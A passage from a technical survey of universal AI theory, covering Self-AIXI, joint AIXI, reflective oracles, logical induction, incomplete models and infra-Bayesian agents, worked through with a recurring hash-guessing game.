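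Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's, but Wyeth and colleagues identify gaps in the argument. The argument requires $\zeta$ to be a mixture over a class of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own, and the original paper gives no such class. The policies that use a reflective oracle form one. The argument also requires the agent to be "reasonable off-policy", a condition on situations that its own choices would not produce. Nobody has shown that this condition holds for any combination of policies and environments.

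Self-AIXI saves some planning, but its predictions take just as long. If it has a reflective oracle, it can query the oracle about its own policy instead of simulating that policy. Otherwise, its self-model is as hard to compute as the other universal mixtures.

### Predicting actions and percepts as one sequence

Self-AIXI has separate models of itself and its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a simpler agent, joint AIXI, which treats actions and percepts as a single sequence and applies the universal prior to the whole sequence. This is the most direct way to let AIXI's hypotheses explain its own behaviour.

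The change affects how the agent learns. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight and have predicted every percept equally well. The agent then presses left, which the first hypothesis predicted with probability 0.9 and the second with 0.1. AIXI's hypotheses take actions as given, so the weights stay equal. For joint AIXI, the odds become nine to one in favor of the first hypothesis, so the agent's own action has changed what it expects from the environment.

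Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the next percept. If a 20-bit program describes this rule, AIXI's mixture gives the correct percepts a joint probability of at least $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, however long the history becomes, so its predictions must become almost certain.

The analysis of joint AIXI uses a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it. An adversary who knows the universal predictor's probabilities can choose the other bits so that the predictor infinitely often gives the repeated bit a probability below some fixed level less than 1.

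Suppose the level is 0.9 and the adversary chooses the actions. After $k$ such failures, the probability joint AIXI assigns to all the correct percepts together is at most $0.9^k$. This probability is below $2^{-20}$ after 132 failures and approaches zero as the failures continue. No fixed number of points then bounds joint AIXI's extra loss compared with the 20-bit rule, so joint AIXI lacks the guarantee that makes AIXI's predictions reliable.

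The missing probability belongs to programs that print the history up to the latest action and then print nothing more. For example, just before the percept, programs that print the correct next bit might have 60% of the weight, programs that print the wrong one 1%, and programs that print nothing more 39%. Dividing by the 61% that continue raises the probability of the correct bit from 0.60 to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this correction, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the right percepts in every deterministic environment that its hypotheses cover, whatever actions are taken. Whether the correction also works in environments that involve chance is an open problem.

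The failure requires an adversary to choose the actions, but joint AIXI chooses its own and might never produce the harmful sequence. Its actual behaviour is unknown, because its choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class and no theorem describes them.

A reflective oracle fixes the prediction failure. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that a universal predictor with such an oracle learns any computable rule for selected bits, even if no computable rule governs the others. The proof constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule for the selected bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the others. The oracle makes those forecasts available to programs, so the hypothesis is in the predictor's hypothesis class.

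The predictor's total loss can therefore exceed this hypothesis's by only a fixed number of points. Both lose the same amount on the copied forecasts, so the difference comes from the selected bits. In the environment that repeats the action, the hypothesis loses nothing on the percepts, so the predictor's total loss on them is limited. Ordinary Solomonoff induction has no such hypothesis in general, because its forecasts are only limit computable. Kusum's result also covers rules that specify probabilities.

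### Embedded universal predictive intelligence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops joint prediction into a theory of interacting agents. Each agent has beliefs about universes, where a universe consists of the agent's own policy and its environment, including any other agents. The agent predicts both its percepts and its actions, then uses the predictions to plan.

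If an agent's actions are evidence about its environment, they are also evidence about similar agents. In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that expects a near-copy of itself to make the same choice with probability 0.9 expects $0.9\times3=2.7$ from cooperating and $0.9\times1+0.1\times5=1.4$ from defecting, so it cooperates. If it thought its choice revealed nothing about the other player's, defecting would look better whatever it expected the other to do.

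Philosophers disagree about which of these calculations is rational. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, which here is cooperation. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of an agent's action, which do not include its copy's choice. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential approach for agents that are part of the world they predict.

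They also argue that the universal prior leads to such beliefs without any special assumption about similarity. Suppose a program for an agent takes 10,000 bits. A universe with two unrelated agents of this size takes about 20,000 bits to describe, while one with two copies of the same agent takes about 10,000 bits plus a short instruction to use the program twice. The prior therefore gives far more weight to the universe with copies than to any particular universe with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

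Their agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. This does not guarantee that an agent's beliefs about untried actions are correct. For example, an agent that has always cooperated with its copy may still be wrong about what would happen if it defected.

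The convergence theorem requires a grain of truth, which Meulemans and colleagues obtain by building on reflective oracles. These oracles let the agents predict one another without an endless chain of simulations, but the agents have no limit on computing time. Wyeth and Hutter consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach to agents that are part of their environment, but they call its unlimited computation a serious limitation and say that it leaves unclear how the agent would treat its own improvement.

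### Reflective oracles with a time limit

The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* tries to add such a limit, starting with an oracle that has to be right only about programs that finish within a time polynomial in their input $n$. This does not actually limit the oracle, because a program can simulate a long computation for $n$ steps and, if the computation is still running, ask the oracle what the same program would print for the input $2^n$. Writing down $2^n$ takes only about $n$ steps, so each program in the chain stays within its limit. Starting from 10 steps, the limits grow to 1,024 and then to about $10^{308}$.

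The post's solution is to prevent programs from gaining time through the oracle. The first program sets limits on running time and question length, and every program further along the chain must stay within them. Only finitely many questions are then possible, and the post argues that a consistent set of answers exists and that an algorithm can compute it. One commenter thought the existence proof wasn't rigorous enough but expected it to work. The author thought this oracle could probably support a reflective version of AIXItl, but did not construct one.

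Even the limited oracle lets a program complete a calculation that takes exponentially many steps, provided the intermediate results stay short. The program carries out a few steps, writes down the intermediate result, and asks the oracle what an identical program would print if it continued from there. That program would do the same, and so on until the calculation is finished.

With one question to this oracle, the agent can also find out whether a 512-bit string $h$ is the SHA-512 hash of some 256-bit string. Suppose a program picks a 256-bit string at random, applies SHA-512, and prints a 1 if the result is $h$. If $h$ has such a preimage, the program prints a 1 with probability at least $2^{-256}$, and otherwise it never does. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above $2^{-257}$. The program runs SHA-512 only once, so it stays within a modest time limit, but the oracle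 has to give the right answer.

A reflective oracle thus lets an agent include itself among its hypotheses, but in doing so also gives it answers that no known method can compute in a feasible time. The time limit applies to the programs that consult the oracle, but a real machine would also have to compute the oracle's answers, including the one about the hash.

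## Assigning probabilities to facts not yet proved

After a thousand rounds of the hash game, a person would expect the next string to be a hash too, although nobody can check this until the preimage appears. AIXItl cannot use this expectation because its claims must be valid for every possible string. The time-bounded mixture never forms this expectation because it assigns probabilities to percepts, not to mathematical facts about them. Another approach assigns a probability to the sentence "$h_n$ is a hash", based on whether similar sentences have turned out to be true or false.

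### The Benford test

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant and colleagues propose a minimum standard for probabilities assigned to facts not yet proved. It relies on Benford's law, under which the first digit in many collections of numbers is $d$ with frequency $\log_{10}(1+1/d)$, so about 30.1% of the numbers begin with a 1. Powers of 3 provably follow this law.

The Benford test uses powers of 3 that grow extremely fast, written $3\uparrow^n3$. The first is 27 and the second is $3^{27}$, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s, and nobody will probably ever learn its first digit. An algorithm passes if it runs within a set time limit and the probability it assigns to "the first digit of $3\uparrow^n3$ is a 1" approaches $\log_{10}2$ as $n$ grows.

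An algorithm could pass by having the number 0.30103 written into its code. The generalised test therefore requires the right limit for every irreducible pattern, a set of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin. A fast program must be able to recognise the members of the set, and each member must be provable or disprovable. There must also be a constant $c$ such that, for every program $W$ of $k(W)$ bits that quickly selects some of the members,

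$$|r(m,W)-p|<c\,k(W)\sqrt{\frac{\log\log m}{m}}$$

Here $r(m,W)$ is the share of true sentences among the first $m$ that $W$ selects, and $p$ is the probability of the pattern. So no short, fast program can find a large subset in which the share of true sentences is far from $p$. Real coin tosses would meet this condition with probability 1. It is conjectured that the Benford sentences also meet it.

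The paper's algorithm looks for comparable sentences. To evaluate sentence number $N$, it tries the probabilities $0, 1/N, 2/N,\dots,1$. For each candidate $P$, it considers pairs of short programs $X$ and $Y$ that both accept sentence $N$. $X$ defines a class of sentences and $Y$ narrows it. The algorithm goes through the narrowed class in order, searching for proofs, until it reaches a sentence it cannot settle in time. If it has settled $Q$ sentences and a share $F$ of them are true, the score is

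$$\max\left(K(X),\ \frac{|F-P|\sqrt{Q}}{K(Y)\sqrt{\log\log Q}}\right)$$

where $K$ is a program's length in bits. For each $Y$, the algorithm finds the $X$ with the lowest score, and then takes the highest of these scores over all $Y$. It outputs the $P$ for which this figure is smallest. The term $K(X)$ discourages contrived classes, and dividing by $K(Y)$ gives less weight to contrived ways of narrowing them.

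Suppose the algorithm has settled 10,000 sentences and 30.1% of them are true. Before division by $K(Y)$, the second term is about 0.07 for $P=0.3$ and 13 for $P=0.5$. With a million sentences and the same percentage true, the term for $P=0.5$ rises to about 123. Short programs that reveal the true frequency therefore eventually rule out every other probability.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm passes the generalised test. If the programs it runs are limited to $T(N)$ steps, the algorithm needs on the order of $T(N)\,N^4\log T(N)$ steps. For sentence 1,000 and a limit of a million steps, this is about $2\times10^{19}$ steps, which would take more than 600 years at a billion steps per second.

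The time limit makes this theorem unhelpful for hashes. The limit depends on a sentence's number in a list of all sentences, and $T(N)$ is at least $N$. There are $2^{512}$ sentences of the form "$h$ is a hash", so at least half of them are numbered $2^{511}$ or higher. A program with that many steps can try all $2^{256}$ inputs, so the algorithm can settle such a sentence by brute force.

### Logical induction

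*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes programs that cooperate only after proving that their opponent will cooperate. An agent facing an unfamiliar program may need to assign a probability to that program's cooperation before any proof is available, and Levine suggests logical induction as one way to do this.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence $\phi$ has a ticket that pays a dollar if $\phi$ is true, and $\mathbb P_n(\phi)$ is the ticket's price on day $n$. A deductive process, such as a slow search through all proofs, adds theorems to a public list as the days pass.

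A trader is a program that writes a trading strategy for each day. The strategy specifies how many tickets to buy or sell at any given prices, and these amounts must change continuously with the prices. A trader is efficient if it can write the strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$.

Whether a trader has beaten the market depends on the value of its holdings in every plausible world. A world labels each sentence true or false, and it is plausible if the labels are consistent with the theorems listed so far under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

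For example, suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one ticket a day may be losing money in some plausible worlds until the theorem appears on the list. From then on it gains 50 cents a day in every plausible world, so it exploits the market. The exploitation criterion rules out only unlimited gains that an efficient trader can make at limited risk, whereas Ramsey and de Finetti's betting argument ruled out any sure loss, even one that only a logically omniscient bettor could arrange.

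Garrabrant and colleagues show how to compute a logical inductor for any deductive process. Their construction uses three procedures:

- MarketMaker finds prices at which a given trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.
- Budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that it cannot lose more than a fixed budget.
- TradingFirm combines an endless list of budgeted traders, considering more of them each day, into one trader that exploits the market if any efficient trader does.

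Setting prices against this combined trader protects the market against every efficient trader.

MarketMaker works because traders respond continuously to prices. Suppose one trader buys $10(0.7-p)$ tickets at price $p$, where a negative number means selling, and another buys $30(0.9-p)$. At 85 cents, the first sells 1.5 tickets and the second buys 1.5, so their orders cancel. If the sentence is true, the second trader gains 22.5 cents and the first loses as much. With many sentences, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.

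### What a logical inductor learns about hashes

The theorem closest to the hash game is called provability induction. Let $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ be theorems, and suppose some algorithm can write down $\phi_n$ in a time polynomial in $n$. Then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb P_n(\phi_n)=1$$

The proofs may be arbitrarily long, and the deductive process may find each one long after day $n$. If all the sentences are disprovable, the limit is 0.

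To see why, consider a trader that buys a ticket for $\phi_n$ when its price on day $n$ is below 95 cents. The trader waits until the theorem appears on the list and collects its dollar before looking for another cheap ticket. If such tickets appeared infinitely often, the trader would gain more than five cents each time while never risking more than a dollar, so it would exploit the market. The full proof uses a trader whose trades vary continuously with prices, but the idea is the same.

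Applying the theorem requires a version of the game in which the strings grow, because SHA-512 yields only finitely many sentences, and a deductive process that finds every theorem would eventually settle them all. In round $n$ of this version, a one-way function turns an $n$-bit string $s_n$ into a $2n$-bit string $h_n$, and the sentence for that round is "$h_n$ is a hash". An efficient trader cannot try all $2^n$ possible preimages.

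If a fixed, fast program generates the game, both hypotheses hold, because the program can write down the sentence for any round and each sentence is a theorem, proved by $s_n$. So from some round on, the price of "$h_n$ is a hash" is above 99 cents before the preimage appears. A price this high would be wrong for almost every other string the environment might have shown.

In the original game, coin tosses determine the strings, so no program can compute $h_n$ from $n$ and the theorem does not apply. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that a logical inductor could receive a random bit every day, but their paper does not cover that version. The trading argument should still work if traders can read the strings, since a patient buyer of cheap tickets would still collect a dollar each time.

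When the truth of the sentences follows no efficient rule, a logical inductor learns its frequency. A sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{i\le n}w_i\,\mathrm{Thm}(\phi_i)}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i}=p$$

for every weighting $w$ in a certain class, where $\mathrm{Thm}(\phi_i)$ is 1 if $\phi_i$ is provable and 0 otherwise. The weights lie between 0 and 1, add up to infinity, and come from an efficient rule that may respond continuously to the market's prices. In effect, no such rule can pick out sentences that are true unusually often or unusually rarely. If an efficient program can also list the sentences, then $\mathbb P_n(\phi_n)$ tends to $p$.

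Given a one-way permutation, a simple program can list the sentences "the preimage of the string of $n$ zeros begins with a 1" for each $n$. If no efficient rule predicts the first bit better than a coin toss, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to these sentences tends to 1/2 as $n$ grows, even though the probability it assigns to "the string of $n$ zeros has a preimage" tends to 1.

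Suppose that one string in ten is random instead of a hash. The price should settle at 90 cents if coin tosses from outside choose the rounds with random strings, though this again needs the version with random bits. If a fast program chooses them instead, some efficient trader can run that program to identify those rounds. The sequence is then not pseudorandom, and the price must approach zero in the rounds with random strings and a dollar in the others.

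### Sentences about the market's own prices

A logical inductor is computable, so the same diagonal construction applies to it as to any other computable predictor. Let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "on day $n$, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, $\chi_n$ is true and its ticket is worth a dollar. Otherwise, $\chi_n$ is false and the ticket is worth nothing.

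Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ tends to 50 cents. If the threshold in the sentence is 80 cents instead, the price tends to 80 cents. Traders could profit by buying if the price stayed clearly below the threshold, or by selling if it stayed clearly above. Near the threshold, a trader would need to know which side of it the price was on, and the continuity rule prevents traders from reacting sharply to such a small difference.

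Each day's price is still far from the sentence's truth value of 0 or 1. But for the 80-cent threshold, the share of true sentences so far comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. Like the calibrated forecasters described earlier, a logical inductor matches frequencies on these sentences without predicting individual outcomes.

### Evidence that arrives late

In the hash game, the agent learns each preimage after making the choice it would inform, but before making the next one. This short delay causes few problems. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's average error tends to zero on any efficiently chosen subsequence in which an efficient program can settle each sentence before the market has to price the next. Individual prices can still be wrong, as long as those that are too high balance those that are too low.

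Suppose instead that the preimage of $h_n$ appears only in round $10n$. Garrabrant and colleagues handle such cases in their paper on unbounded delays with EvOp, the algorithm that scores two forecasters only on predictions made after the previous scored outcome is known. EvOp could then score about seven predictions in the first million rounds, roughly those in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on. In the original game, it could score nearly every round on which the forecasters disagree.

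One could instead give later predictions less weight, but choosing suitable weights requires knowing how fast the delays grow. If each coin determines the outcome of ten times as many predictions as the one before it, dividing the loss on prediction $n$ by $n$ gives each coin a similar weight. But if the $k$th coin determines $10^{10^k}$ predictions, the latest coin again outweighs all the others.

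EvOp's convergence bound depends on a function $g$ that limits how long outcomes can take to arrive. Even if the forecasters always disagree, the bound applies $g$ repeatedly, and higher confidence that EvOp has converged requires more repetitions. If $g(n)=2^n$, the first four applications, starting from 1, give 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth gives a number with 19,729 digits. If some outcomes never arrive, the bound is infinite.

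EvOp also has no guarantee that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. In a logical inductor, the prices of the two approach a total of one dollar along any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can list. *Logical Induction* also adapts EvOp's idea to handle delays in learning the answers. Even if many sentences depend on the same unknown coin-like fact, their prices tend to 50 cents, provided the facts are unpredictable on subsequences sparse enough for each answer to arrive before the next sentence.

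Late evidence can also be one-sided. Suppose nine strings in ten are hashes and the rest are random. A preimage soon confirms each hash, but showing that a string is not a hash may take an exhaustive search. A reasoner that counted only the settled sentences would conclude that every string is a hash. The Benford algorithm avoids this by stopping at the first sentence it cannot settle, and EvOp waits for the outcome of each prediction it has chosen to score. In a logical inductor, a ticket on an unsettled sentence can be worth a dollar in one plausible world and nothing in another. A trader that pays 95 cents for every ticket is therefore losing money in some plausible worlds, even if all its settled tickets have paid. With these safeguards, learning may have to wait for the exhaustive search.

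### From prices to choices

Garrabrant and colleagues note that logical induction is not a method for making decisions. Comparing conditional prices, an obvious way to use it for decisions, can fail for actions the agent never takes. An example of a conditional price is the price of "I press 1 and receive a dollar" divided by the price of "I press 1".

Suppose an agent presses 0 in every round of the hash game. The price of "I press 1" has fallen to a tenth of a cent, and the price of "I press 1 and receive a dollar" has fallen to zero. The price of receiving a dollar conditional on pressing 1 is therefore zero, so the agent keeps pressing 0. No trader can profit by correcting this conditional price, because both sentences are false in every round.

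*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the problem by having the agent test actions. In each round $t$, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward as $\alpha_t$, and then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the recommended option and comparing the actual reward with the promised one.

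A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions. The first is that it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha_t-r_t)\le0$$

The other condition concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. Let $h_t$ be the reward that a hypothesis promises in round $t$, and let $M$ be the set of rounds in which the agent tests it. The hypothesis has the record

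$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t)$$

If the hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent's estimate, the hypothesis's record must fall without limit over those rounds. So the agent may keep ignoring these higher promises only if it keeps testing the hypothesis and keeps receiving less than promised.

In the hash game, one hypothesis always recommends button 1 and promises the full reward of 1. Every test of this hypothesis yields the promised reward, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero. The agent can therefore estimate a reward below 1 in only finitely many rounds. Since it must not overestimate on average, its average reward must approach 1, so it must press button 1 in almost all rounds. This argument does not depend on whether the current string is a hash.

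This agent also copes with the uneven stakes that can make AIXItl press 0 forever. On a scale where \$5,000 is a reward of 1, the \$1 reward for pressing button 1 is 0.0002. A suspicious hypothesis might recommend button 0 in every round and promise \$5,000. The agent has to test it infinitely often, but could limit the tests to rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The 20 tests in the first million rounds would cost \$20 and leave the hypothesis with a record of −20.

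AIXItl forms a new suspicion for each string, whereas here one hypothesis makes the same promise about every string, so all its failures count against it. A hypothesis that promises \$5,000 in only one round doesn't need to be tested, because its promise exceeds the agent's estimate at most once.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option guarantees at least a certain reward, such an agent's average reward eventually reaches at least that level. The same holds for options that give a certain reward on average, if the individual rewards are random or the hypotheses can't predict them better than chance. If a bet that $h_n$ is a hash pays 1 nine times out of ten, with no pattern the hypotheses can predict, the agent learns to value it at 0.9.

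The approach also handles a choice that depends on the agent's own program. Option $a_0$ pays one half. Option $a_1$ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses $a_0$, and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its own choice and always prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. The bounded agent learns from the payoffs it receives. Choosing $a_0$ always pays one half and choosing $a_1$ always pays nothing, so the agent comes to choose $a_0$ in almost all rounds.

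Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that seeks only the best reward in the current round, ignoring how its choice affects later rounds. Such an agent would not give up a dollar now to get two dollars in the next round. Their theory also can't be used to decide how to bet on a single conjecture, since all its requirements concern long sequences.

### Limits of computable probabilities

Logical induction gives no guarantee for any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so one could set every price to zero for the first million rounds of the hash game. The price of "$h_n$ is a hash" can therefore take arbitrarily many rounds to reach 99 cents and stay above it.

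*Logical Induction* also concedes that its algorithm uses computing time inefficiently. Allowing only faster traders, such as those that run in time proportional to $n^2$, would make the market faster, but it would miss more patterns. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. A designer therefore cannot use the theory to predict whether a particular machine would learn the hash game in a thousand rounds or in $10^{100}$.

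On any given day, a logical inductor's prices may also break the laws of probability. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic can satisfy two of these laws together: every theorem of Peano arithmetic has probability 1, and the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of A and B whenever A and B are provably incompatible.

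Suppose such a function existed. A program could go through all sentences of arithmetic in order and label each one true or false, making sure that all the labels so far had a positive joint probability. At least one of the two labels would always work, and the program could find it by calculating the probabilities more and more precisely. A theorem could never be labeled false, since its negation has probability zero. The program would therefore label every sentence of arithmetic consistently and in agreement with all the theorems. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can do this.

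Mercier and colleagues show that it is impossible to approximate the probabilities even from below alone or from above alone. Limit-computable functions that obey these laws do exist, but one can never tell how close an approximation is. Mercier and colleagues consider such functions useless in practice because, for finite beings, a near miss is no better than a large one.

Logical induction makes this trade-off. Its prices are computable every day, and they converge to probabilities that obey all the laws. Those final probabilities are only limit computable, because the impossibility result rules out computable ones. Violations of the laws shrink toward zero over time on sequences of sentences that an efficient program can list.

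A logical inductor's final probabilities avoid a problem with cousin_it's retracted proposal to update the universal prior on proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the probability the universal prior gives to a growing list of arithmetical truths must tend to zero, so probabilities conditional on that list may be badly behaved. In contrast, a logical inductor's final probability that all the axioms of any given consistent theory are true together is positive, provided a program can list the axioms.

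A logical inductor remains uncertain of some true statements even in the limit. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so an inductor that learns from its theorems never becomes certain that it is consistent. But for any computable function $f$, the price on day $n$ of "no proof of at most $f(n)$ symbols leads to a contradiction" tends to a dollar. Similarly, if a program never halts but the axioms cannot prove this, the inductor never becomes certain that it runs forever, but the price on day $n$ of its halting within $f(n)$ steps tends to zero. The side program that Leike used to leave AIXItl without candidates is an example.

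## Learning rewards without predicting everything observed

The payment in the hash game depends only on the button, so an agent could learn that rule without explaining the strings or assigning a probability to "$h_n$ is a hash". This is hard for a universal agent because each of its hypotheses describes the whole history, so a hypothesis about the payment must also account for 768 bits of strings in every round.

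### Predicting selected bits

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that Solomonoff induction can learn a rule for some bits of a sequence even if the others follow no rule. The theorem concerns a computable function $f$ that takes the bits so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If $f$ makes infinitely many predictions about a sequence and all of them are right, the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the correct bit at those positions tends to 1. The other bits may be random, or an adversary may choose them.

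The theorem covers normalised Solomonoff induction, which rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 so that they sum to one. The unnormalised version can fail because, like joint AIXI, it loses probability to programs that stop printing.

The theorem holds because marking the end of a string takes extra information, much as specifying round $n$ does in the hash game. If a program prints the history and then breaks the rule, we can detect the violation, because $f$ is computable, and stop the program there. The program therefore describes a finite string, including where it ends. The proof relies on a lemma that, in the long run, programs that print exactly the history and halt have a negligible share of the weight compared with all programs whose output begins with the history.

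Lattimore and colleagues took this lemma from an unpublished proof by four other mathematicians. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) say they could not find a public version of the proof, but one of their results implies the lemma.

In the hash game, $f$ can abstain from predicting the strings and the buttons, and predict only that a dollar follows button 1 and nothing follows button 0. These predictions are right in every round, so the predictor becomes certain of the payment for the button pressed, whatever the strings are. But if the player always presses 0, the theorem does not determine what the predictor expects from pressing 1. The theorem also assumes a predictor with unlimited computation, which could recognise the hashes anyway.

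Lattimore and colleagues left three questions open. One was whether the result extends to rules that involve chance, and Kusum has since proved that it does for predictors with a reflective oracle. Another was whether the result still holds if $f$ may run forever instead of abstaining. The third was how quickly the errors shrink, where an error is the probability given to the wrong bit. They suggested that the sum of the errors might be at most a constant times the length of the shortest program for $f$.

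Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the sum can be infinite, even for the rule that every second bit repeats the one before it. The errors can shrink so slowly that, given the other bits that will appear, the predictor assigns probability near 1 to the rule holding next time but probability zero to it holding forever. Such sequences together have probability zero under every computable probability rule. If coin tosses choose the strings in the hash game and a computable rule chooses the buttons, such a sequence will almost surely not occur.

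Raising each error to a power $\gamma$ greater than 1 makes the sum finite. For a $k$-bit rule, the general bound on the sum is of order $k^{2\gamma}2^{\gamma k}$. The bound improves to roughly $k^{1+\gamma}$, up to logarithmic factors, if a program with a known time limit computes each selected bit from the bits since the last selected one. The payment rule in the hash game meets this condition.

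A predictor does much better if it receives the other bits as inputs and never has to predict them, as AIXI receives its actions. If $p_n$ is the probability given to the $n$th selected bit, then

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-p_n)\le k\ln 2+O(1)$$

For a rule of 50 bits, the first term is about 35. A hypothesis about the payment then doesn't need to describe the strings, so its weight doesn't change when they appear. This predictor is still incomputable.

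### Incomplete models

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) allows a hypothesis to constrain some features of the observations and leave the rest open. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences (any mixture of two members is also a member). A model of the hash game could contain every distribution under which each payment matches the button. The strings are hashes under some members, coin tosses under others, and all zeros under one.

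Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts approach, with probability 1, every model on the list that contains the true distribution. This holds even if the environment reacts to the forecasts. For example, a program that simulates the forecaster and picks the most surprising strings cannot stop it from learning the payment rule.

For the sequence of repeated bits, the theorem also covers pairs a fixed number of steps ahead. The probability the forecaster assigns to the two bits of such a pair being equal, before it has seen either, tends to 1. In the discussion of cousin_it's retracted proposal, Kosoy had pointed out that there was no known proof of this for Solomonoff induction.

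The method resembles logical induction. Each model has gamblers whose bets are profitable if the model is true and the forecast lies outside it. The forecaster chooses probabilities at which the gamblers together make no net profit. If its forecasts kept falling outside a true model, one of that model's gamblers would gain without limit, which is impossible. Kosoy does not analyse how much computation it takes to find these probabilities.

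Rules that leave some things open can also be harder to learn. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), a learner predicts a set of labels. It makes a mistake if the set lacks the observed label or contains a label that the true rule forbids. Suppose there are 1,000 situations and 1,000 hypotheses, and hypothesis $k$ requires the label 1 in situation $k$ but allows 0 or 1 in all the others. If each hypothesis instead allowed only one label in every situation, a learner could eliminate at least half of the remaining candidates after each mistake, so it would make at most nine. With the ambiguous hypotheses, it may make 999, because each observed 0 rules out only one of them.

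The number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length, so the number of mistakes could grow exponentially with the length of the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's general bound is also exponential, though they do not know whether it has to be.

### Choosing by the worst case

Under an incomplete model, an action can have many different expected rewards. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, evaluates each policy by its lowest expected reward across the distributions consistent with the model. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value.

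For one round of the hash game, write $a$ for the button, $r$ for the payment in dollars and $\pi(h)$ for the probability that the agent presses 1 after seeing $h$. The hypothesis $\mathcal B$ contains every distribution in which $r=a$ with certainty, while $h$ and $s$ are arbitrary. The value of the policy is then

$$V(\pi)=\min_{P\in\mathcal B}\mathbb E_P[r]=\min_h\pi(h)$$

Always pressing 1 has value 1, and always pressing 0 has value 0. A policy that presses 1 only if the string passes some test also has value 0, since $\mathcal B$ includes distributions under which the string always fails. The agent therefore presses 1 without checking the string.

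The agent can also give several hypotheses ordinary weights and average their worst-case values. A rival hypothesis that reverses the payment in round $n$ is $K(n)+d$ bits longer, so the ordinary rule outweighs it by a factor of $2^{K(n)+d}$, as for AIXI. Neither hypothesis assigns any probability to the strings, so the policy that is best before the round does not depend on which string appears.

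Suppose instead that the agent assigns no weights to the ordinary rule and its reversal, but puts both into one set and allows the environment to switch between them in every round. Always pressing 1 and always pressing 0 both have a value of 0, while tossing a fair coin has a value of one half. The agent would therefore toss a coin in every round, however often button 1 had given a reward. The designer still has to decide which suspicions to include in a set and which to weigh against one another.

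When an observation rules out some possible futures, an infra-Bayesian agent stores the expected reward from those futures as a constant for each distribution in its set. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan. If the set has only one member, the update is the same as Bayes' rule.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first small agents of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one experiment, the agents chose between two arms, one with a 70% chance of a reward of 1 and the other with a 30% chance. In "risky" worlds, the 70% arm occasionally gave a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent prepared for the worse case instead of assigning a probability to the world being risky.

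In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy for an agent that knows the true world. A Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1%, when it was 99%, had a median regret of about 610. When given the correct chance, the Bayesian agent did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues note that their regret bounds are still linear, so they do not guarantee that the average loss per round shrinks.

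### Regret bounds

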